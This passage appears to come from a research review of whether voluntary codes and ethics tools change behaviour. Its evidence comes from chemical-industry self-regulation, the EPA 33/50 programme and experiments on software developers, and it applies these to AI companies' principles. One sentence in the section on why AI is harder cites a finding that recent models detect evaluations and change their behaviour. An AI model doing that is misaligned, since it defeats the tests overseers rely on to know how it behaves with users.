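A voluntary code that can't punish its members will probably attract companies that want the reputation for joining but don't change their practices. Lenox (2004) discusses three obstacles of this kind in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers may join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), members may shirk after joining (moral hazard), and some companies may benefit from the improved reputation without helping to earn it (free riding).

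### Two companies that share a reputation

Suppose that two AI companies sell similar products, and the public can't tell them apart well enough to blame only the careless one. Thorough safety testing costs a company $6 million a year. It also raises trust in both companies, which is worth $4 million to each of them. Company A's yearly gain, in millions, then depends on what both companies do:

| | B tests | B cuts testing |
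|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2 | −2 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4 | 0 |

If company A cuts its testing, it saves 6 and loses 4, so it is 2 better off whatever company B does. B faces the same numbers, so both cut testing and gain nothing, although each would have gained 2 if both had tested. Signing a code, even if both companies do it, doesn't change these figures.

Now add an inspector who catches a company that has cut its testing with probability q, and a penalty of F. Cutting still gains a company 2, but it costs qF on average, so testing pays if qF is greater than 2. An inspector who catches one offender in four needs a penalty above 8. With a penalty of 10, the average cost of cutting is 2.5:

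| | B tests | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 2 | −2 |
| **A cuts testing** | 1.5 | −2.5 |

Testing is now the better choice in both columns. The companies need both the inspector and the penalty, because qF is zero if either is missing. They would even agree to pay for the inspections themselves if they cost each company less than 2.

Cooperation can also happen without an inspector. If A is so large that its own testing is worth 7 to it, A will test even if B does nothing. King and Lenox make this point about Du Pont, which had so much at stake in the reputation of chemicals that it would gain by joining a code even if others took advantage.

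A threat of regulation has a different effect: it makes each company want to do whatever it expects the other to do. Suppose new rules will cost each company 10 unless both test. If A expects B to test, it gets 2 by testing and −6 by cutting, so it tests. If it expects B to cut, the rules are coming anyway, and A gets −12 by testing and −10 by cutting, so it cuts. An unenforced code can help here because it gives each company a reason to expect the other to test. It couldn't help in the original example, because a company that trusted its rival's promise still gained by breaking its own. Employees who will object to a launch only if their colleagues do are in much the same position as these companies, so an unenforced code might matter to them too.

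### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, launched a code called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which made it far more detailed than Salesforce's guidelines, but like them, it set no thresholds. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could try to satisfy it by saving office paper.

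Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive, which no outsider had to check. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the example's terms, q was low and F was close to zero.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the plants. For each plant, King and Lenox added up toxic emissions, weighted by how dangerous each chemical is, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that industry.

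The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, as the club theory predicts. They also polluted more than similar companies, which contradicts the signalling theory and fits decoupling. But heavy polluters may have joined because they had the most to learn from other members, or members may have reported their emissions more fully.

After joining Responsible Care, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on King and Lenox's score. That difference is small beside the typical spread between companies of 0.8 points. King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any lasting difference between joiners and others. Companies still appeared to improve more slowly as members, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because few companies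 changed status after 1990. The data are therefore weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm and somewhat better evidence that it did not speed up members' progress.

Emissions from the whole industry, however, fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members misses some of the benefit, and the pre-emption theory, which allows for improvement among non-members, has more support than it first appears to. But Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which may have pushed non-members harder if they had more catching up to do.

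Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would offset roughly four years of that decline.

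The study handled selection with instrumental variables, which affect whether a company joins but have no effect of their own on the plant in question. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant is dirtier when the parent has joined for such a reason, membership is the likely cause. The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant. In this example, though, that would make membership look better than it was, so it could not explain a rise in pollution.

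The size of the rise is uncertain. An earlier version of the analysis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants. In a plain comparison, members polluted about 20 per cent more per employee than non-members. With the instruments, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 per cent, and the main estimate was compatible with a range from a 2 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. Most of the original gap was therefore a selection effect, because companies that found it hard to cut pollution were more likely to join. Both versions make a large reduction unlikely.

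The same programme seems to have done better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that members' safety improved. A possible reason is that an explosion is hard to hide and destroys the company's own property, whereas extra emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A code may work better when companies already have some reason of their own to follow it.

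### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's account of King's research, similarly reports that successful programmes tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The chemical association adopted the impartial checks, requiring every member from 2005 to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

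*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change. It used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, with instrumental variables for the decision to join, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

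The auditors certified that a company had a management system for setting goals and reviewing progress, but they set no limit on emissions, so these results do not show that monitoring fails in general. In the two-company example, this is like an inspector confirming that A has a testing department without asking whether it ran the tests. An AI company that hired auditors to confirm that it holds ethics reviews would be buying a similar service.

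### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and by 50 per cent by 1995. It invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 accepted. A company could drop out without penalty. Even so, the EPA reported that industry as a whole reached the 50 per cent goal a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases of the listed chemicals fell by 59 per cent and non-participants' by 43 per cent.

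Researchers still dispute how much of this the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining reduced releases, after correcting for the kinds of company that joined. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, followed 319 manufacturing companies from 1989 to 1995. They modelled each company's likelihood of joining and used the model to adjust for hidden traits that affected both joining and pollution. They credited the programme with cuts equal to over 45 per cent of participants' 1990 releases, much more than Khanna and Damon's estimate, which Innes and Sam put at under 19 per cent.

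There is reason to doubt that figure. In Innes and Sam's sample, participating companies cut releases by an average of 50 per cent between 1991 and 1995, and the others cut theirs by 34 per cent. If joining accounts for 45 points, participants would have cut very little without joining, while other companies cut a third. This is possible, since participants were larger and may have found cuts harder, but the result would then depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Innes and Sam also found that between 70 and 85 per cent of the effect came in the first year, which could also happen if companies signed up for cuts they had already planned.

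Two other papers found no effect. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) attributed the fall in emissions to a trend independent of the programme. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) compared 2,034 plants within 197 participating companies. Some plants had made their own pledge and others had not, and the pledge made no difference to emissions. Comparing plants within the same company controls for differences between companies, but it can't detect a change that head office ordered at every plant. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used records of which plants took part, but found that participants cut their releases significantly faster.

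On balance, the 33/50 programme has a better record than Responsible Care, though its true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a substantial cut in pollution. Public reporting can't explain the difference, because plants in both programmes reported to the same government database. The 33/50 programme did have a list of chemicals, a baseline year and a numerical target, and more than four-fifths of participants set specific targets of their own.

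33/50 also had the backing of a regulator, the EPA, which said officially that participants would get no relief from enforcement. Yet Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced a plant's inspections by between 26 and 37 per cent, depending on the model, and its chance of facing enforcement action by 44 per cent. Companies with a recent enforcement action against them were more likely to join. Participation was also higher in states where more people belonged to the Sierra Club, an environmental group, and companies in those states cut pollution more. Both findings support the pre-emption theory. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join, so there is little evidence that 33/50 worked as a signal to shoppers.

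Two programmes can't show whether the numerical target or the regulator mattered more, and results from other programmes suggest that neither guarantees much. Resources (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, summarised case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, with effects ranging from zero to 28 per cent and 33/50 far ahead of the others. Energy programmes typically achieved about 5 per cent, even when governments offered tax relief for joining. Stronger incentives mainly brought in more members. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade press report, Darnall and Sides pooled nine earlier studies and found that voluntary programmes fell short of expectations. Darnall's explanation is that non-members may set themselves harder and more specific goals than the programme's.

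Nuclear power may be the strongest case for self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, US operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful and called the government regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of an operator, and one of these cases ended in an ordered shutdown. Here q and F were both well above zero. But practically every operator belonged, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the judgment that the institute succeeded depends on Rees's reading of the history.

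### Codes that companies write for their own staff

Responsible Care and 33/50 each covered many companies, whereas Salesforce wrote its guidelines for itself. The most comparable research is on business codes, which companies write to tell their own employees how to behave. In 2008 Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz reviewed studies of whether such codes work. Some of the studies found a benefit, and others found a weak effect or none.

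Kaptein and Schwartz blame the contradictory findings on differing definitions, poor data and methods, and a lack of theory. Suppose one researcher counts lawsuits at companies with and without a code, and another asks employees whether the code has made them more honest. Neither method measures what the code changed. The first researcher may find that companies with codes face more lawsuits, because a scandal often prompts a company to write one. The second may find a large benefit, because employees like to think well of themselves.

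Research on voluntary codes lacks a theory of how they work, which matters as much as the lack of data. If a code works as a focal point, its effect should depend on whether staff know the text, whether a clause is specific enough to quote, and whether managers tolerate objections. A study that records only whether a code exists would combine companies that meet all these conditions with companies that meet none, so its results would likely be mixed. Experiments can avoid self-selection by assigning codes at random, but they have trouble reproducing the pressure of a real launch.

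### Why AI is a harder case

Researchers could test Responsible Care because they largely agreed on what to count, and every large plant had to report the same chemicals in the same units. King and Lenox still had to weight the chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of phosgene, once used as a chemical weapon, is worse than a pound of food colouring. Their weights correlated at only 0.43 with a newer EPA set and at 0.13 with one from Purdue University, but their conclusions were the same with the Purdue weights.

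AI has no agreed measure for most of what companies promise in principle sets. Companies do not agree on what safety covers, and even a refusal rate depends on how researchers count refusals. Measurement may also be getting harder. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so a good test result may not describe how the model behaves with customers.

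It is also difficult to find a comparison group for AI developers. Only about one chemical company in ten belonged to Responsible Care, and many owned several plants. But only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, and if nearly all of them publish principles, few similar companies remain to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this problem in other concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a code at the same time. Comparing a developer before and after it adopts a code mixes the effect of the code with the effect of a new model, because a developer may replace its model within months, while a chemical plant makes much the same product for years.

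A further obstacle for the focal-point theory is that most software developers have no professional licence to lose. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) contrasts software with medicine, which has a shared goal, a long tradition of professional ethics and licensing bodies that can end a career. A doctor who refuses an order can say that obeying would risk their licence. A developer without one may have only the company's principles to cite, and the company can rewrite them.

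A voluntary code has some advantages in AI that it lacked in the chemical industry. A few developers can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could, and each has a larger share of the industry's reputation at stake. Customers also notice some failures. A business whose AI agent invents refund policies will complain or leave, which gives its supplier a reason to improve accuracy with or without a code. As with accidents at chemical plants, a principle may get results most easily where companies already have other reasons to act.

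Some principles are also easier to measure than others. For sustainability, electricity use is fairly comparable to tonnes emitted, and for disclosure, an outsider can measure the share of AI agents that carry a label. Either principle could have a programme like 33/50, with a baseline year and a target. It is hard to say what anyone would count to measure empowerment.

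## Experiments that give developers a code or an ethics tool

Studies of Responsible Care had to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Experiments can avoid this selection effect because researchers randomly choose which developers read a code.

Few researchers have run experiments that give a code or an ethics tool to people who build AI. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, counted only two controlled experiments among 161 studies. The best-known experiment on software developers predates today's generative AI products, and it tested a professional code rather than a company's principles.

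### A code and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) says its code of ethics should "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether it does. They recruited 63 third-year software engineering students, who received course credit, and 105 US professionals with at least five years' experience, whom they found through a paid survey company.

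All participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly assigned group of 29 students and 49 professionals learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They read a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab. The other 34 students and 56 professionals learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then worked through the same eleven short scenarios in random order, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure".

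Most of the vignettes came from real dilemmas. McNamara and his co-authors first interviewed colleagues, but concluded that people might not remember their ethical decisions or want to discuss them face to face. They instead sorted 82 posts from an online forum for software engineers into six topics, such as code quality, honesty to customers and the responsibility to report a problem. Two vignettes resembled famous cases. In one, an engineer can take code home, as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo did. The other was like the Volkswagen scandal, in which software kept a diesel car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected a test.

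The researchers ran a separate statistical test for each vignette. With the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each test, eleven independent tests would give at least one about 43 per cent of the time, so they corrected for the number of tests. They found no significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. Excluding two students who had barely looked at the code didn't change the result.

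This result agreed with an earlier experiment, which McNamara and his co-authors had set out to replicate. Cleek and Leonard (*Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?*, 1998) gave seven scenarios to 150 business students and concluded that corporate codes did not influence their decisions.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of AI guidelines, called the newer result "disillusioning". NC State's press release was headlined *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), but the data support only the much weaker claim that Murphy-Hill made in the release, that "we were unable to find any effect".

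### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

Some of the gaps between the two groups of professionals were fairly large. These are seven of the eleven vignettes:

| Vignette | Chose option A, with the code | Chose option A, without it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 35 of 49 (71%) | 28 of 56 (50%) | +21.4 |
| Second scenario from Cleek and Leonard | 17 of 49 (35%) | 11 of 56 (20%) | +15.1 |
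| Responsibility to report | 35 of 49 (71%) | 33 of 56 (59%) | +12.5 |
| Code quality | 32 of 49 (65%) | 30 of 56 (54%) | +11.7 |
| Volkswagen-like | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5.4 |
| Waymo-like | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) | −0.5 |
| User data collection | 15 of 49 (31%) | 22 of 56 (39%) | −8.7 |

The 12.5-point gap on the responsibility to report has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6 to +31 points. So the code may have made no difference, or it may have changed the answer of one professional in eight, or even one in four.

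McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results. They give no power calculation, which estimates how big an effect a study can reliably detect, but the group sizes are enough for one. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap on this vignette, before any correction for multiple tests, the gap has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 0.26,

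or 26 percentage points. Here 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent, and 0.65 is the share of all the professionals who chose option A. The code would have had to move that share from 59 to about 85 per cent. For the smaller groups of students the figure is about 31 points.

The correction makes an effect even harder to detect. If the code affected only one of the eleven vignettes, the result there would have to reach a significance level of 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, which would require a gap of about 34 points.

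If the code's true effect were 12.5 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about three times in four, even without the correction. Detecting it reliably would take about 230 people in each group. At the price paid for the professionals in 2018, that many participants would have cost about $17,500.

Treating the intellectual property vignette as a success would be equally wrong. On its own, that gap would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, but one such result in eleven tests is unremarkable. The students' answers don't support it either, since 45 per cent of those with the code chose option A, against 47 per cent of those without it.

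The Volkswagen-like vignette gives somewhat better evidence against the code, and it also produced the experiment's most interesting side finding. After the questionnaire, 19 of the 63 students mentioned the real scandal, and none of them had said they would write the cheating software. The other 44 were more willing to write it (p = 0.013). The published table identifies the options only by letter, but option A must be the cheating one, because 47 students chose option B and at least three of them must have mentioned the scandal. Therefore 12 of the 44 who did not mention it, or 27 per cent, said they would write the software.

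McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases might influence them more than a code does. The comparison is weak because nobody chose at random which students knew about the Volkswagen scandal, and students who follow such news may care more about ethics anyway. Students who recognise the story can also tell which answer the researchers would approve of. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so we can't check whether the same pattern holds among professionals.

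Among the professionals, 42 out of 105 chose the cheating option, and the share was slightly higher in the group given the code. The confidence interval makes it unlikely that the code reduced this share by more than about 13 points. This is a poor result for a code whose principles include avoiding harm and being honest, since cheating looks like one of the clearer cases.

Even a larger version of this experiment would leave the question about company principles mostly open. The control group received a general statement that ethics mattered instead of the written code, so the difference between the groups would not include any effect of mentioning ethics. Some people in the control group may already have known the ACM code.

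The answers were also hypothetical, which might hide an effect or exaggerate one. If a code can't change an answer that has no consequences, it seems less likely to change a decision that delays a launch. But each participant answered alone, with no colleagues to persuade, so the experiment is a poor test of the focal-point theory.

The ACM code is also broader, covering all of computing, whereas a company's AI principles may tell staff to cite sources or to have generated code reviewed before it goes live. Staff might find more specific text easier to apply, or they might ignore it just as readily as a general code.

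Earlier experiments with simulated decisions give mixed results, much as Kaptein and Schwartz found for business codes generally. McNamara and colleagues cite six that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. One of the six, Peterson's *Computer ethics* (2002), found that clear computer guidelines were associated with more ethical intentions only among business professionals who did not believe strongly in universal moral rules. A code that helps elsewhere might therefore have no benefit in a company where most people believe strongly in such rules.

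### Aids that developers have to use

Developers can read a code in a few minutes and don't have to do anything with it afterwards. Other researchers have tested tools that developers use while they work on a project.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, started by observing a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates, training material and step-by-step instructions for responsible AI. The data scientists largely ignored them. One skipped the fairness questions on a design template, and another, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none. The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender bias had led staff to think ethics only concerned other people's projects.

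They therefore built a tool that uses a language model to write "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm done by the developer's own system. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours. A simple request to the same model produced blander stories. In ratings done mostly by a language model, 78 per cent of the sticky stories counted as surprising, compared with 35 per cent of the plain ones.

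The researchers then tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not responsible AI enthusiasts. To attract non-enthusiasts, they advertised a study of how to evaluate machine learning and screened 291 responses. Participants filled in two parts of Microsoft's responsible AI assessment form for a project of their own, listing whom the system might harm and how. All of them did the first part without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly gave them either plain or sticky stories.

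| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first part, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second part, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed in the second part | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The differences in time and in new categories are too large to attribute to chance, even in so small a study. According to the paper's introduction, people with sticky stories spent ten times more time identifying harms, but in minutes they spent twice as long as people with plain stories and three times as long as they had spent on the first part.

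The extra time and the longer lists are harder to interpret. The recorded time includes reading the stories, and participants could ask for more; one spent 31 minutes on five stories. The tool also deliberately picked stories about varied kinds of harm, so a participant who adapted them would list more categories without thinking harder. The comparison between stories and no stories is weaker still, because the part without stories always came first. A facilitator also sat with the participants while they thought aloud, which doesn't happen when someone fills in a compliance form.

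A principle can fail simply because a developer doesn't recognise the cases it covers. In the first part of the session, participants had a fairness goal, a definition of when it applied and a table to fill in, which is more than an engineer gets from Salesforce's guidelines. Six of the 29 still listed no harms. One of them worked on code generation and thought that the harms in that field were very low. After reading the stories, this participant accepted that a model could work worse for programmers who don't write in English, and was surprised that this counted as responsible AI.

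Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants to find out whether any effect had lasted, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, tightening labelling standards and adding safety filters. None of the three from the plain-story group reported a concrete change to a project. These replies are the study's only hints of an effect on development decisions. They are self-reports, and people who had made changes were probably more likely to answer. Nahar and colleagues draw no statistical conclusion from them.

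A company can also make an ethics method compulsory. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five teams of four or five undergraduates who had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for making ethical decisions. Each team designed a prototype of a futuristic product during a ten-week course at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, and the researchers interviewed the teams afterwards.

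The students disliked the method. One team called it "a burden" and said they remembered it only after they had designed something. No team thought that considering ethics had been crucial to its success, and none came to want, of its own accord, to keep using RESOLVEDD. Yet the requirement produced a written record of each team's ethical decisions and the reasons for them. It also seems to have affected at least one design. After discussing how people might misuse its vehicle, one team decided to register the owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it.

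In practice, the teams dealt with ethical questions in group discussions and then used the nine steps to report their thinking. One team said it had got "much more" out of those conversations than out of the method. Vakkuri and Kemell report that reflecting on ethics became socially acceptable within the teams. This is roughly what the focal-point theory predicts, since all the members knew that their teammates were also obliged to raise the subject. The method helped less with accountability. Teams either could not agree on who would answer for a product that hurt someone or passed the responsibility to the user.

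The researchers conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes developers more responsible, even if they use it unwillingly. Their design can't establish this, because every team used RESOLVEDD. The students also had lectures on ethics, regular sessions with teaching staff and a poster to present, any of which could have prompted the same discussions. Vakkuri and Kemell leave open whether another method would have worked as well. The students' complaints at least suggest that they weren't just saying what their teachers wanted to hear.

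### Measuring the software instead of the answers

These studies recorded choices in a questionnaire, entries on a form and recollections in an interview. None measured a finished AI system, which is typical. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 responsible AI tools, a category that includes checklists, documentation templates and fairness software. Most of the evaluations were small laboratory studies of usability. They seldom examined effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues define as a causal relationship between using a tool and its intended outcome.

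An ethics tool can be usable without being effective, and vice versa. A template that records where a dataset came from may be pleasant to fill in and still not prevent misuse of the data. RESOLVEDD might have irritated its users but improved a design. Companies that choose ethics tools by usability may end up with the ones that require the least effort from their staff.

One experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), did measure the software. About 400 machine learning engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematics scores from the details on a job application. Most were on a university training course and did the task as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers could also change an applicant's gender and see whether the prediction changed.

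The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One group received training data that represented the population properly. The other three received data with a realistic flaw, where some kinds of people were missing more often than others. Of these three groups, one received nothing else, one also received a plain reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one received the reminder and a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the missing people.

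The reminder is the closest of these to a published principle. It made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their errors, but did little to reduce bias, the tendency to err in a consistent direction. An engineer who takes more care after a reminder may well produce a more accurate program that still disadvantages the same people.

In the technical paper, engineers who understood the advice and followed it reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group's programs were worse overall than those of engineers who had only the reminder. Turning a principle into instructions therefore isn't enough if staff lack the time or skill to carry them out. Better data reduced bias most, and about a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder once they had it. A company that wants fairer products should probably spend money on better data before refining the wording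 of its guidance.

Cowgill and colleagues warn that their results may be specific to this setting. The engineers worked alone on a short assignment, writing programs that predict a number rather than generative AI. The reminder also addressed the exact problem they were working on, whereas a company's principles cover all its products.

Later experiments are closer to current practice, but they don't test a company's AI principles. *Codes of ethics in IT* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a multimedia version of the ACM code with 225 students and professionals. If the trial split them evenly, it could reliably detect a gap of about 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no choice, compared with 26 in earlier work. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) compared security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions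 and written guidelines by giving 76 freelance developers a password-storage task, where researchers can check the code itself.

Developers now also write ethical instructions for coding agents, AI programs that write software. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined such instructions in agents' configuration files and found that they focus more on developers than on end users or society. The paper proposes benchmarks to test whether the instructions change what an agent does. Such a test would be easy to do, since a researcher can run the same job a thousand times with the instruction and a thousand times without it. It would not show whether the instruction changes what a manager decides to release.

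### The field experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned developers to work with or without their own company's AI principles and then examined what they released. A large company with, say, 200 teams each building a customer-service agent could run such an experiment. It would have to randomise whole teams instead of individuals, because colleagues talk and work on the same product.

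The experiment would divide teams into four groups, all of which could already read the principles on the company's website. Some teams would carry on as usual. In others, every member would receive the text privately. A third group of teams would each go through the text together in a meeting, so that everyone knew that everyone else had read it. The remaining teams would have the meeting and also a specific rule, such as a confidence level below which the agent must not answer, with a named person responsible for it. If principles work as a focal point, the meeting should have more effect than the private message. If they fail because they haven't been turned into specific rules, only the rule should make much difference.

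To measure the outcome, an outside tester who did not know which group each team was in would ask every released agent the same questions, including some that the agent could not answer from its documents. The tester would count the right answers, the invented ones and the refusals, and note whether the agent disclosed that it was an AI. The company's records could show how many launches each group delayed or dropped.

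An experiment with four groups of 50 teams would reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no outcome such as disclosure, which is no better than the ACM experiment. Using two groups of 100 would lower this threshold to about 20 points. Testing every agent both before and after the experiment would also help, as would having several companies run the same design.

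A company can test a set of principles without permanently leaving half its staff without guidance. When it adopts or revises the principles, it can introduce the text to some teams in January and to the rest in July, and compare the two groups in June. Salesforce could have done this around the start of 2025, when it removed "must" from its guidelines, by keeping the old wording in force for half of its teams.

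Like the comparison of plants within the same company in the 33/50 programme, this experiment would miss any change that head office ordered everywhere, such as a disclosure label on every agent. It would also need a company willing to commit in advance to publishing the result, including a finding that its principles had changed nothing.

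## What developers report in surveys and interviews

Instead of running that experiment, researchers have mostly asked the people who build AI what they do. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of how industry practitioners handle responsible AI. This term usually refers to work on making AI systems fair, safe, private and explainable. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Some used more than one of these methods. Only three involved watching people at work, and only two used controlled experiments.

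The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they know the field well but are partly assessing their own work.

Interviews can reveal decisions that leave no public trace, such as a team's decision to delay a launch after an ethics review. They are much weaker evidence of what caused those decisions, because someone who remembers the delay can only guess whether the team would have delayed the launch anyway.

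### More staff and checklists, but low priority

Deng and colleagues found that work on concerns such as fairness and explainability had clearly grown. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of these as relevant to their jobs until a researcher raised the subject. Fairness testing usually depended on one person who cared, or it followed a public complaint. From about 2023, interviewees described specialised posts, regular in-house tests and written internal policies. Some companies had turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists backed by audits. In 2020 researchers found that developers rarely used fairness checklists in their daily work, but by 2024 data scientists and product managers were adapting them to their own tools.

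Most comparisons over time question different people in each round, so a rise in awareness could simply reflect who replied. Emmanuelle Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, these practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, regardless of their own experience with such work. Company principles are only one possible cause of this shift. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, and the practitioners were three years further into their careers. The first interview may also have made them more aware of the subject.

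More than 120 of the 161 papers nonetheless report that companies give responsible AI low priority compared with other AI development. Both findings can be true. For example, if a company's ethics staff grows from 5 to 20 while the number of AI engineers grows from 500 to 4,000, the company has four times as many ethics specialists, but each covers 200 engineers instead of 100.

The figure of 120 counts papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't measure how many companies have it or how badly. More than 100 papers also report that guidance is too abstract to apply. One of them is Jacques Bughin's 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the US and Europe. According to Deng and colleagues' summary, the survey found that organisations were struggling to apply the guidelines that big technology companies publish, largely because the guidelines don't correspond to particular stages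 of development.

### Deadlines, targets and authority

Interviewees give fairly consistent reasons why the work gets low priority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting companies. Their coworkers were usually friendly, and one interviewee, whom the researchers call Kate, said everyone was happy to help. But these coworkers often did not carry out the ethics staff's recommendations.

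One reason was that the companies organised work around product launches, so teams were likely to set aside advice that would delay one. Managers also rewarded results they could measure, and harms that didn't happen are hard to measure. Ethics staff relied on persuasion, but frequent reorganisations meant they kept losing the contacts they had built up.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 US professionals who worked on AI ethics. They asked separately whether the interviewees had managed to establish new procedures and whether those procedures had changed any products. Ethics staff had often succeeded in adding documentation or a review to the release process. They had less success changing the products, because product teams owned them and could decline advice.

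Decoupling also covers policies that companies carry out faithfully but that achieve little. For example, a company could hold an ethics review for every product without changing any product as a result. Ali and colleagues note that this kind of decoupling is more common where outcomes are hard to measure, as they are for most AI principles. The spread of checklists and reviews since 2023 suggests that fewer companies are ignoring their policies, but it is weak evidence that the policies change products.

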